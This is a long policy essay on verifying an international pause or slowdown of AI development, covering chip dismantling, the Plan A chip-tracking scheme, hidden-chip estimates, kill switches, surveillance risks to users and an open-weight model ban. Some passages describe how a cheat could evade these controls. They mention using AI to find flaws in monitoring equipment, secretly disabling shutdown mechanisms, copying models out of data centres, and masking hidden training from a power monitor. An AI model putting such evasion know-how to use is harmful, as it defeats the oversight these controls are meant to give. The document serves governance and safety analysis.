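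It would also make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) describes an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the many chips that would remain under the plan to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to developing more powerful AI if the rules broke down. A country that had dismantled its chip industry would have to rebuild it first. Larsen adds that limiting mainly computing rather than algorithms would make a plan easier to enforce.

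Buying the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would cost about $600 billion, at about $30,000 each. Used chips should be cheaper, but the stock has grown since then, and the figure excludes the cost of the factories. The world would also lose the AI services that people now depend on.

Krueger says consumers would give up little besides AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. This is probably too optimistic if governments close whole factories, because the most advanced ones also make phone chips. Governments could instead ban only AI chips, which Scher and colleagues say are easy to tell apart from phone chips. But inspectors would then have to keep watching the factories, and a country that left the agreement could resume production sooner.

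Krueger accepts that governments might still have to watch former employees of the chip industry to make sure they were not secretly rebuilding it, but says this would not approach mass surveillance. His claim would be true if officials watched a few thousand key engineers, but less convincing if they watched all of the roughly one million people who work for the main hardware companies.

### Hidden chips after a shutdown

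Dismantling legal chips would make any hidden chips more valuable. A country that hid 100,000 H100s would have 0.5% of the world's computing power if there were 20 million legal ones, and its secret project would struggle to keep up with legal developers. If governments destroyed the legal chips, the same country would have the most powerful AI cluster in the world and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

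A project that size would be difficult to conceal. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators would take about one tanker of fuel a day, so 100,000 chips would need about ten. A country could instead spread the chips over many small sites, but using them together would then be harder.

If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, as in the earlier illustration, about 35,000 would be left after ten years. But better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. If they tripled the amount of useful training each chip could do every year, the hidden stock's training capacity would grow by a factor of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a year. It would stay roughly constant only if algorithm research slowed to a tenth of its present pace.

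A shortage of chips would itself slow research, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. It is uncertain whether the slowdown would be tenfold. If it were smaller, governments would still want to restrict algorithms, so dismantling would not spare researchers from restrictions.

Early tracking would therefore be at least as useful for dismantling the chips as for monitoring them. A buyback without a registry would miss the chips held by people with the worst intentions, because they would not come forward. Krueger also warns that the plan becomes less effective every year as more chips spread around the world.

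### The objection from tyranny

Some critics think that enforcing a halt would be more dangerous than continuing AI development. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for a 2023 debate, AI researcher Nora Belrose doubted that countries would ever agree to a worldwide pause, but opposed one even if they did. Belrose argued that enforcing it would require something like a global government, which would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". Belrose counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because humanity might never recover from it.

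Belrose did not develop the point but referred readers to others, including Matthew Barnett. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett distinguishes moratoriums that scientists or governments soon lift, such as the 1974 one on genetic engineering, from those that become permanent bans. He thinks an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good and would be substantially worse than a brief one.

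The objection is stronger against the MIRI draft than against the pause that most people had in mind in 2023. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, reports some agreement that governments would ban models trained with more compute than, for example, GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the MIRI limit. The draft would also require monitoring of much smaller projects, restrict research and last indefinitely.

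Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built and controlled one, one to ten people might end up with more power than anyone in history. A halt would give societies time to decide how to prevent that.

This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it compares the agreement only with an unrestrained race. It does not show that the agreement would be safer than a milder one that tracked chips and capped the largest training runs without policing research. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon would also see little benefit to weigh against the new powers.

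The draft does not create a world government. Its technical body would have no army or spies and would rely on national governments for both. But two already powerful governments would control it, and one of them is a dictatorship. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also cite the US government's existing extensive surveillance, including of Americans, as a precedent, but this is unlikely to reassure critics who worry about tyranny.

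Some of the powers would be much more useful to a tyrant than others. A list of data centres would not help a government find its political opponents, but a switch that could disable their computers might help it act against them. The research rules would give officials a list of people with rare skills, a reason to question them and the authority to forbid publications. The head of the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research for 30 days without the Council's approval.

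Ending the halt would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. But the United States and China would both have to consent to any amendment, so either could prolong the restrictions indefinitely. An agreement that expired unless both governments renewed it would reduce this risk, though anyone hiding chips would then know how long they had to wait.

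## AI 2040's Plan A and the tracking of almost every chip

Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A has an intended end date. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit best known for a 2025 forecast called *AI 2027*, published the plan in July 2026 as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies keep training new models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The companies must publish their research, and a joint body decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

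Letting AI advance makes monitoring harder, because anyone who cheats can start from a more capable model. Plan A therefore aims to account for almost every AI chip in the world.

### From the factory to the whitesite

The deal should work even if both governments try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, explains how inspectors would follow the chips:

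1. The two governments take control of new chips by ordering the few companies that design and make them to supply licensed customers alone. Auditors from both countries check that they do.
2. Officials find the existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to the rest.
3. Owners move their chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can enter.
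4. Engineers install verification equipment at the whitesites, and the auditors confirm that nobody has tampered with it.

Buyers would have to register with the government and get permission before reselling chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Data centres would have to pass inspections of their defences against hackers. Data centres that trained AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they had declared.

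The equipment would probably resemble the designs described earlier, and Astral Codex Ten says it would take one to two years to get ready. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, also wants engineers to prepare modifications that would let existing chips run models but not train them. These would be useful if a deal were reached before the equipment was ready.

### Where the 98.5% figure comes from

The AI Futures Project estimates that officials could find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both Chinese cheating and American enforcement are competent. Under those assumptions, it is 80% confident that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% of chips left unfound therefore appears to be a pessimistic figure near the top of that range rather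 than its best guess.

In the story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan by the research organisation Forethought, puts China's share before the deal at 8%, or 16 million. The table compares three possible sizes for a hidden stock of chips.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Equivalent share of China's chips |
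|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed where the story has China cheat | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
| Authors' median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 9% |
| Implied by the 98.5% figure | 3 million | 1.5% | 19% |

The last column matters because Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in whitesites, which does not follow if the estimate refers to the world's computing power. China could hide almost a fifth of its own chips and still leave 98.5% of the world's chips accounted for. The hidden project would be the same size either way, but American legislators might react very differently if told that 1.5% of the world's chips were hidden than if told that almost a fifth of China's were.

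Three million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 hours. They would draw about 2.1 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same work, and China could spread them over many sites. Still, AI 2040 says that other governments would very likely detect even a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents at some point after the deal began.

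Smuggling is a reason to doubt the 98.5% figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3.3% of the world's stock at that time, more than twice the share that Plan A would allow to escape tracking. The same chips would be only 0.3% of the stock in 2029, so the smuggled share then will depend largely on whether smuggling keeps pace with legal sales. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from Beijing, and many may be in ordinary data centres that China would declare under a deal.

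Chips from Chinese factories might be harder to trace. Officials could compare TSMC's production records with the chips they found, but for chips made in China before the deal, they would have to rely on records from companies that the Chinese government could order to lie.

### Why a hidden project would be slow

AI 2040's Plan A estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the deal. It assumes that about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research in 2029. Those 100 million are about 33 times the covert project's 3 million, so the comparison seems to be with all the developers together, not with any single one.

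The danger is that the project would reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. Forethought reports the authors' estimate that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. Applied in reverse, this rule gives a rough time for a hidden project:

years needed ≈ *D* × *R*^0.7

Here *D* is the number of years the leading developers would have needed, and *R* is how many times more computing power they had. The exponent is 0.7 because 10^0.7 is about 5. If *D* is one year and *R* is 33, the hidden project needs almost 12 years. This fits the estimate in *AI 2040* of more than a decade, as reported by Astral Codex Ten.

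| Share of world's chips hidden | Years needed if the explosion had not begun | Years needed if developers were halfway through it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 41 | 20 |
| 0.75% | 19 | 9 |
| 1.5% | 12 | 6 |
| 3% | 7 | 4 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 |

The deal in the story lasts 11 years, so a project with 1.5% of the chips would finish at about the time the deal was due to end, while one with 3% would finish around 2036. The plan has a comfortable margin if AI 2040's median estimate of the leak is right, but hardly any if the leak is at the top of the estimated range and nobody detects it.

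These times are sensitive to the choice of comparison. If a single developer with 25 million H100-equivalents could have completed the explosion in a year, a hidden project with 3 million would need only about four and a half years. AI 2040's full model is more detailed than this rule, but it also requires choosing a comparison.

Research could also leak to the hidden project and speed it up. This is one reason Plan A has AI improve mainly through more chips while regulators hold back better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects. However, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that most chips wear out after about five years of use. At that rate, a hidden project that needed 12 years would have to replace its whole stock twice without buying from audited factories.

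### What an earlier start would change

The rule above also shows how much starting tracking earlier would help. Suppose that searches of old records miss 5% of the chips sold before tracking began, while registration at the factory misses 0.5%. Suppose also that the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and reaches 200 million chips when the deal begins, and that a single cheat gets every missed chip.

| Tracking begins | Chips registered at the factory | Missing H100-equivalents | Years a hidden project needs |
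|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the deal | None | 10 million | 5 |
| One year before | 70% | 3.7 million | 10 |
| Two years before | 91% | 1.8 million | 16 |

The miss rates are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values. Because the stock is growing fast, most of the chips in use on the day of the deal will be less than two years old. Governments that want a deal in 2029 could therefore track most of them by starting in 2027, even if they missed every chip sold before then.

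AI 2040 is at least as concerned about how advanced AI will be when the deal begins. It says hidden projects become much more dangerous if AI is already doing much of the research, as the right-hand column of the earlier table illustrates. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that there was a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI.

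If that guess is right, there is little time to prepare. If work began in January 2027, verification equipment that takes one to two years would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. The most advanced on-chip features would be ready at the end of 2034, based on the eight-year estimate that Ansari cites. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* had already listed chip tracking, on-chip mechanisms and an international registry as requirements for this kind of agreement.

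The deal also can't last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms will keep improving until a university's hardware could train a dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten expects this to take a few decades and says a deal between countries that distrust each other would then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is meant to finish well before then.

### Disabling a rival's data centres

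Plan A would also let each country quickly destroy most of the other's computing power, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If one country caught the other cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the buildings. Astral Codex Ten notes that the countries might have to start with cruder kill switches because the cryptographic ones might not be ready.

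The threat has to be this severe because the deal allows so many new chips, which Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder. According to Forethought, total computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040.

| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days |
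| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

Hidden chips would become a tiny share of the total, while the declared ones became far more dangerous. Inspectors at a whitesite would eventually have only hours to notice a violation and respond. Monthly visits or whistleblower tips would be too slow to help, so continuous monitoring would be essential no matter how good the registry was.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. It could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and prepare troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its models elsewhere just before an attack, although this would be difficult under Plan A because the whitesites' internet connections would be very slow and people would be searched for storage devices as they left.

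Forethought worries most that neither government would carry out the threat. China might not destroy American data centres after an American violation because the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return, just as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies.

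Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would let a machine decide whether to commit an act of war. It would also contradict the principle of human involvement in military decisions that Trump and Xi accepted in November 2026, according to Bessent.

Forethought leans towards a different plan. Governments would halt the production of AI chips and the construction of factories for them, and AI would improve slowly through better algorithms. Governments could add chips later if necessary, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. The main drawback is that better algorithms could leak to hidden projects. Early tracking would be even more valuable under this plan, or any other freeze on chip production.

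### Limits on phones and laptops

Someone who could not get AI chips might try to link ordinary devices together. AI 2040 estimates that one frontier training run would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, or 400 to 800 million devices if there are eight billion in total. These devices would work together very inefficiently, because phones have little memory and slow connections. Astral Codex Ten says the largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

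Nobody could secretly recruit that many devices today. But if AI caused an economic boom, factories might produce so many that a cheat could collect enough without attracting attention. Plan A would therefore act if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments would then have two options, which they could combine:

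- **Cap-and-trade.** Governments limit the total supply of ordinary consumer chips, and manufacturers buy and sell permits to make them.
- **Redesigned chips.** Manufacturers change phone and laptop chips so that they cannot train AI, and can then sell as many as they like.

Officials would deal with manufacturers under both options. Buyers might pay more, but they would not need a licence and could keep the devices they already had.

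Redesigned chips would still restrict what people could do with their own computers. A student might be unable to train even a small, harmless model on a new laptop, unless engineers found a way to block only the chips' use in large training runs. The 5 to 10% estimate assumes today's training methods. Better algorithms would reduce the number of devices needed, and governments might then have to act before production doubled.

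### Whether governments would agree

*AI 2040* suggests that China might accept the deal because it is behind in AI and would benefit from an enforced tie. Chinese leaders may also share American fears about losing control of AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, reports similar doubts from other commentators.

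Plan A would greatly narrow the gap. Forethought says the American share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Since companies would also publish their algorithms, China would be much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. The terms most likely to attract Beijing are therefore also the most likely to alarm Congress. Zvi concedes that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but replies that many peace treaties contain concessions that looked impossible until they were signed.

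In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions. Friedman also objects that the plan moves too fast, going from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Canadians might not want thousands of Chinese data centres placed in Canada because American forces could easily bomb them there. Zvi thinks Canadians would accept them for enough money, but that seems too confident, since they would be living beside military targets.

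A deal also needs a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, calls the plan half a deal because it explains in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's computing power but includes no decision procedures. This gap is serious because verification equipment will sometimes raise false alarms. If two governments disagreed about whether a flagged job broke the rules, they would need a response between ignoring it and bombing a data centre.

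A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines a less dramatic dispute. India's lenient regulator approves a new training method that seems harmless. The American regulator, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, takes months to establish that the method may make AI more deceptive. By then, European and American companies have probably copied it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress on algorithms by more than a factor of two and would rather control chips. Another commenter says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators and not from openness alone.

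AI 2040 does not expect governments to adopt the whole plan. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, says in remarks that Zvi quotes that it "isn't likely to happen" but that partial or badly executed versions would still help, because verification and openness about research provide much of the benefit. The tracking system is probably the easiest part to separate from the rest. With a joint registry and auditors at the chip factories, each country could still learn where most of the other's chips were, even without moving any data centres to Mongolia.

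## The dispute over surveillance under Plan A

After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the plan, replied in July 2026. He mostly defended the rules on who may own AI chips, but the most detailed privacy critique was about a different measure, equipment in data centres that could let governments read what people say to AI.

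### Regulating chips like medicines

Alexander distinguishes two ways a regulation can do harm: it can take away something people want, and its enforcement can expand the government's power over everyone else. He thinks Plan A's chip rules would do little of either. They might raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, but the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a 5% increase would set buyers back about seven weeks.

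The enforcement rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Alexander guesses that they would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. The figure is very rough. In a footnote he gives his own estimate as 40th to 75th, a chip expert's as 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's as 60th to 97th. These estimates all measure the burden on companies, so they are weak evidence about the effect on anyone else's privacy.

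His comparison with controlled medicines such as Xanax, described earlier, suits chip makers well but is less reassuring about customers. When an American pharmacy sells Xanax, it records the sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult and investigators can also use. Oregon tried to make the Drug Enforcement Administration get a court order before searching its records, but an appeals court ruled in 2017 that a subpoena was enough, and the agency can issue those itself. A chip registry would contain far fewer private individuals, because hardly any of them buy H100s. But Oregon's experience shows how police can gain access to a database that doctors use to prevent addiction.

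Alexander's contrast between Xanax and cocaine raises a harder problem, since banning something that many people want and can easily hide tends to lead to invasive policing. Plan A would begin closer to Xanax, because AI services would stay legal and a cluster of AI chips is bulky. However, it would ban AI above the capability limit, and some of those seeking it would be companies and governments with far more money than drug users. The comparison with Xanax would hold only as long as forbidden AI needed a data centre, since officers would then have no reason to search homes for it.

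### What banks and chatbot companies already see

Alexander also argues that people already accept more surveillance than the chip rules would add. He says his bank has a record of who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. The Commerce Department's January 2026 conditions for chip sales already included customer checks, and he saw none of Plan A's critics object to them.

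Alexander gives a more troubling example from Canada, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the attack, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should report users. Alexander concludes that companies already monitor chatbot conversations, and that Plan A could end this because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI.

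These examples show that some critics have been selective, but adding to existing surveillance could still do harm. In the Canadian case, a private company chose which messages to examine and whether to call the police. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the American government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if officials have good reason to suspect they contain evidence of wrongdoing. Officials without a good reason would have to lie to the company. If they had their own access to the cables, they would not need to persuade or deceive anyone, and Alexander's essay does not discuss that possibility.

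### Reading the traffic

Plan A would use optical taps, which copy the light signals in a data centre's cables. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that the taps would give governments physical access to nearly all AI use as plaintext, which anyone can read without a key.

Plan A expects AI to do most of the world's work. Companies would use it to design products, and politicians would use it to plan campaigns. Since nearly all capable AI would run in monitored data centres, a government that could read the traffic could read almost everything important in business and politics. The critic likens this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer. Plan A cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it starts from Plan A's own forecast.

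How much inspectors would see depends on the equipment. Under the gateway design described earlier, they would receive only hashes and verdicts on a random sample of jobs, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar arrangement. Chinese inspectors using such equipment would learn almost nothing about an American's conversations. But the American operator would still hold the text, and the American government could demand it. The critic therefore has much more reason to worry about a user's own government than a foreign one.

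*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, which defends the plan against another critic, argues that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would spread power by showing the public and other governments the same things. A reader replied that forcing a company to cooperate uses up a government's political capital, and that the government might lose in court. Those obstacles provide much of the privacy that people have now. To hold AI companies to account, the public also needs to see how they train AI, but not what their customers type.

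### How much AI use would be private

Plan A's main protection for users is zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store their messages. According to the critic, the plan would set three worldwide caps on the computing that serves users, one for each level of protection. The table compares the caps with the stock of chips in Plan A's story, based on an assumed rise from 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029 to 20 billion in 2033, in line with the hundredfold growth Forethought describes.

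| Protection | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Cap as share of 2029 stock | Cap as share of 2033 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Partial ("probabilistic") | 100 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| None | 100 billion | More than the whole stock | More than the whole stock |

The caps look less severe at first than the critic suggests, since users could have at least partial protection on half of the 2029 stock. But if governments left the caps unchanged, that share would fall to half a percent within a few years as the stock grew a hundredfold. Another hundredfold increase by 2040 would bring the stock to two trillion, far above all three caps combined. Governments would then have to raise the caps or use most of the chips for something other than serving users.

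If 100,000 H100s each produced 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier gateway example, together they could write about 17 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,600 words for every person on Earth. That is plenty for casual conversation but far too little for AI agents, which work on their own for hours. At 50 tokens a second per agent, the same chips could run four million agents at once, or one for every 2,000 people. The critic adds that only comparatively weak models would qualify for full protection. A person could therefore ask a weak chatbot about a rash in private, but a business that used agents to plan a product probably could not keep that work private.

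The critic does not define "probabilistic" retention. If it means that providers keep a random 1% of conversations, someone who has ten a day has a 95% chance of having at least one kept within a month. Inspectors use the same arithmetic to catch a cheat with 300 checks. Still, a few conversations would be much less useful to a police force than a complete history.

Zero data retention also leaves some records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a separate proposal by two people who helped write Plan A, suggests how AI companies could prove that they are moving computing power from research to customers. Companies would keep transcripts only for customers without zero data retention, but they would log the account, time, model and number of tokens for every customer. If Plan A used similar logs, officials could find out when a customer with zero data retention used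 an AI and roughly how much text they exchanged.

### Why governments could drop the privacy terms

Under Plan A, a government that cheats on the arms-control terms risks having its data centres destroyed. The critic finds no comparable penalty for a government that stores conversations it promised to delete, and says that Plan A offers only a hope that the promise will be kept.

The gap follows from what each government wants. A secret training run in China would endanger the United States, so American officials would look hard for one. If the US government read Americans' private messages, China would have little reason to object and might want the same freedom at home. Another commenter on the critique asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could have Plan A without zero data retention. The people who would lose their privacy would not take part in the negotiations.

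The plan's main threat, destroying data centres, would also be an absurd response to a few stored chat logs, so it could not protect privacy even if both governments cared about privacy. In a post the day after the plan was published, Larsen described domestic governance as an especially uncertain part of the plan and invited proposals for a regulator that special interests could not capture.

The terms would be easiest to drop after both governments had adopted the plan, because the taps would already be in place and a government could start storing conversations by changing some settings. It might do so secretly, or a legislature might vote for it openly after an attack like the one in Canada. American courts might still protect the content of messages, but Chinese courts could not strike down such a law.

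### Making the privacy terms enforceable

The safest approach is to build equipment that cannot read conversations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports promising results from a coil that measures the electric current flowing into a chip. A monitor trained only on the chip's permitted work detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

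At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although an estimate based on a single alarm is unreliable. An operator could also keep the monitor from detecting training by secretly training a model while inspectors were recording the chip's normal work. The bigger limitation is that inspectors cannot tell from electric current whether someone is asking a permitted AI to help design a forbidden one.

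Cryptography could remove another reason to store conversations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced each response, and suggests they could help verify limits on AI development. If such proofs took little enough computation, inspectors could confirm that a data centre was using an approved model without storing users' questions to rerun them.

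For cases where a computer does have to examine content, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a way to limit what it looks for:

1. The monitor and the party it monitors both sign a document that defines what the monitoring may cover.
2. An open-source AI model checks the messages inside a sealed part of a chip, which proves to both parties that it is running the agreed software.
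3. The system refuses any search that the document does not cover.
4. The parties can widen the search only by signing a new document.

The proposal is designed for an AI developer and a company that uses its models. It would let the developer learn about dangerous use even if the company had zero data retention. Under Plan A, however, the two signatures might come from a government and an AI provider that was afraid to refuse it, or from two governments that both wanted to spy on their citizens. The protocol would protect the public only if it also required consent from someone with a reason to refuse, such as a court or an independent privacy regulator.

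Users' own devices could provide another check. Under Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, an iPhone sends AI requests only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. A phone could similarly refuse to send a message to a data centre that uses an unpublished search rule. Encrypting the message all the way to the sealed part of the chip would also stop anyone from getting a readable copy on the way. A government could outlaw such phones, but it would have to do so publicly.

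Penalties would still be necessary. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their computing figures where false reports are punishable, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial disclosures or under direct regulation. Governments could also punish companies that falsely promise to delete conversations. This would deter companies from breaking that promise for profit, but a different remedy would be needed when a government secretly orders a company to break it. A treaty could let users sue, bar courts from using the stored messages as evidence, and reduce an offending country's share of new chips. Other countries would have to be able to reduce that share without the offender's consent.

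In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) wrote on 1 December 2026 that verification tools were not ready to deploy, so a pause on training at that point would probably mean shutting down data centres. Governments in a hurry to switch the chips back on might then accept taps before the privacy features worked. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the privacy features to pass independent tests first.

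### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can download and run them. Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom", but notes that it involves no searches. The United States and China would stop large companies from making new models, so nobody would check people's computers for older ones.

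The ban would still make people more dependent on monitored services. People can run open models at home, and medium-sized companies can run them on servers they control, without sending anything to a provider. Customers who cannot run a model themselves can buy access from small firms that specialise in privacy. Without new releases, open models would fall further behind each year, and anyone who needed better AI would have to send their questions to a monitored data centre.

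The critic compares open models to encryption, which helps people who never think about it. If only criminals used encryption, using it would be grounds for suspicion. Because many ordinary people use it, the police can infer little from its use, and everyone else can switch to it if they need it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this benefit was large, since so few people run their own models.

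Alexander suggests that the ban might sacrifice little because open models may disappear anyway. He says the latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that a company would spend $10 billion on a model in 2030 and give it away. This is a good argument about the most advanced models, but older abilities get cheaper to reproduce. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate cited earlier, a model that cost $10 billion in 2030 would cost about $120 million to reproduce in 2034. A company could afford to publish that model, but the ban would prevent it from doing so.

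The safety case for the ban is that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* argues that publishing research is safer, because retraining a finished model to answer dangerous questions takes far less computing than building a new one from published code. It adds that outsiders can check training code and data more easily than the billions of unexplained numbers in a model. Several readers disputed this, and one author conceded that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AIs could fully examine.

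Alexander reports that the authors predict that with open research, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power by 2035. No single government could then easily decide what every AI may say. But each company would still run its models in monitored data centres, so open research would not protect the freedom to use AI unmonitored, as open models would.

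Alexander, who defends the plan, also fears that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban but leave out the requirement to publish research. The critic similarly worries that a government would leave out zero data retention. They largely agree that a government could keep the parts of Plan A that give it power and discard the parts meant to share or limit that power.

### Would surveillance be worse without a deal?

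One of Plan A's authors replied under the critique that surveillance would probably be worse in most of the alternatives, because without a deal fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they used it. Only Plan S, the shutdown, could seriously be called less frightening. If the present race continues, the AI Futures Project does not expect humans to keep control of superintelligent AI. It thinks that even if companies made their AIs do what they wanted, a tiny group, or possibly one person, would in effect control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

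The reply gives anyone who accepts that forecast a strong reason to prefer Plan A to an uncontrolled race. It does not show that the plan's privacy terms are good enough, because governments could sign the same deal with better terms. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly would also compare the plan with the present, when there are no taps and people can still download new models. The critic admits that open models probably won't last long even without Plan A, but sees no reason to stop defending them.

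The author also asked whether governments could use any plan, not just Plan A, for authoritarian ends. They could, but some plans would make it easier than others. A government with only a chip registry would have to install new equipment before it could read people's conversations with AI, while much of that equipment would already be in place under Plan A.

In the most useful reply, the author conceded that Plan A would "still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with zero data retention for a much larger share of AI use. Its supporters could therefore give up the terms that most alarm the critic and keep the rest of the deal. But the author also told another commenter that, without the ban, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst of them. Dropping the ban would therefore be a large risk, because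 those defences do not exist yet.

Dropping the ban would also restore less privacy than it seems to. Plan A would move almost all AI chips into whitesites, so a company that downloaded a large new model would still have to run it on monitored hardware. Only models small enough to run on ordinary computers would avoid monitoring. Wider use of zero data retention would protect many more people, but it would leave inspectors with fewer records to recheck. They would have to rely more on power readings, cryptographic proofs and automated filters, and no one has yet tested any of these across a national network of data centres.

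## When dangerous AI can run on ordinary computers

A dangerous model small enough to run on a home computer would escape almost all the monitoring described so far. This is the most serious objection to early tracking, because a registry could list nearly every AI chip and still miss the ordinary computers that could run such a model ten years later.

### A plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists

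The best-known case for AI non-proliferation comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry that the spread of AI with expert skills in hacking and virology would make it much easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe. They deal with rivalry between great powers separately, through deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

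The non-proliferation plan has three parts. Governments would keep records of advanced chips, and the chips would report their locations and need signed licences to operate. AI companies would protect their models' weights from theft. They would also build safeguards into the models, so that a terrorist with an ordinary account could not get help with an attack.

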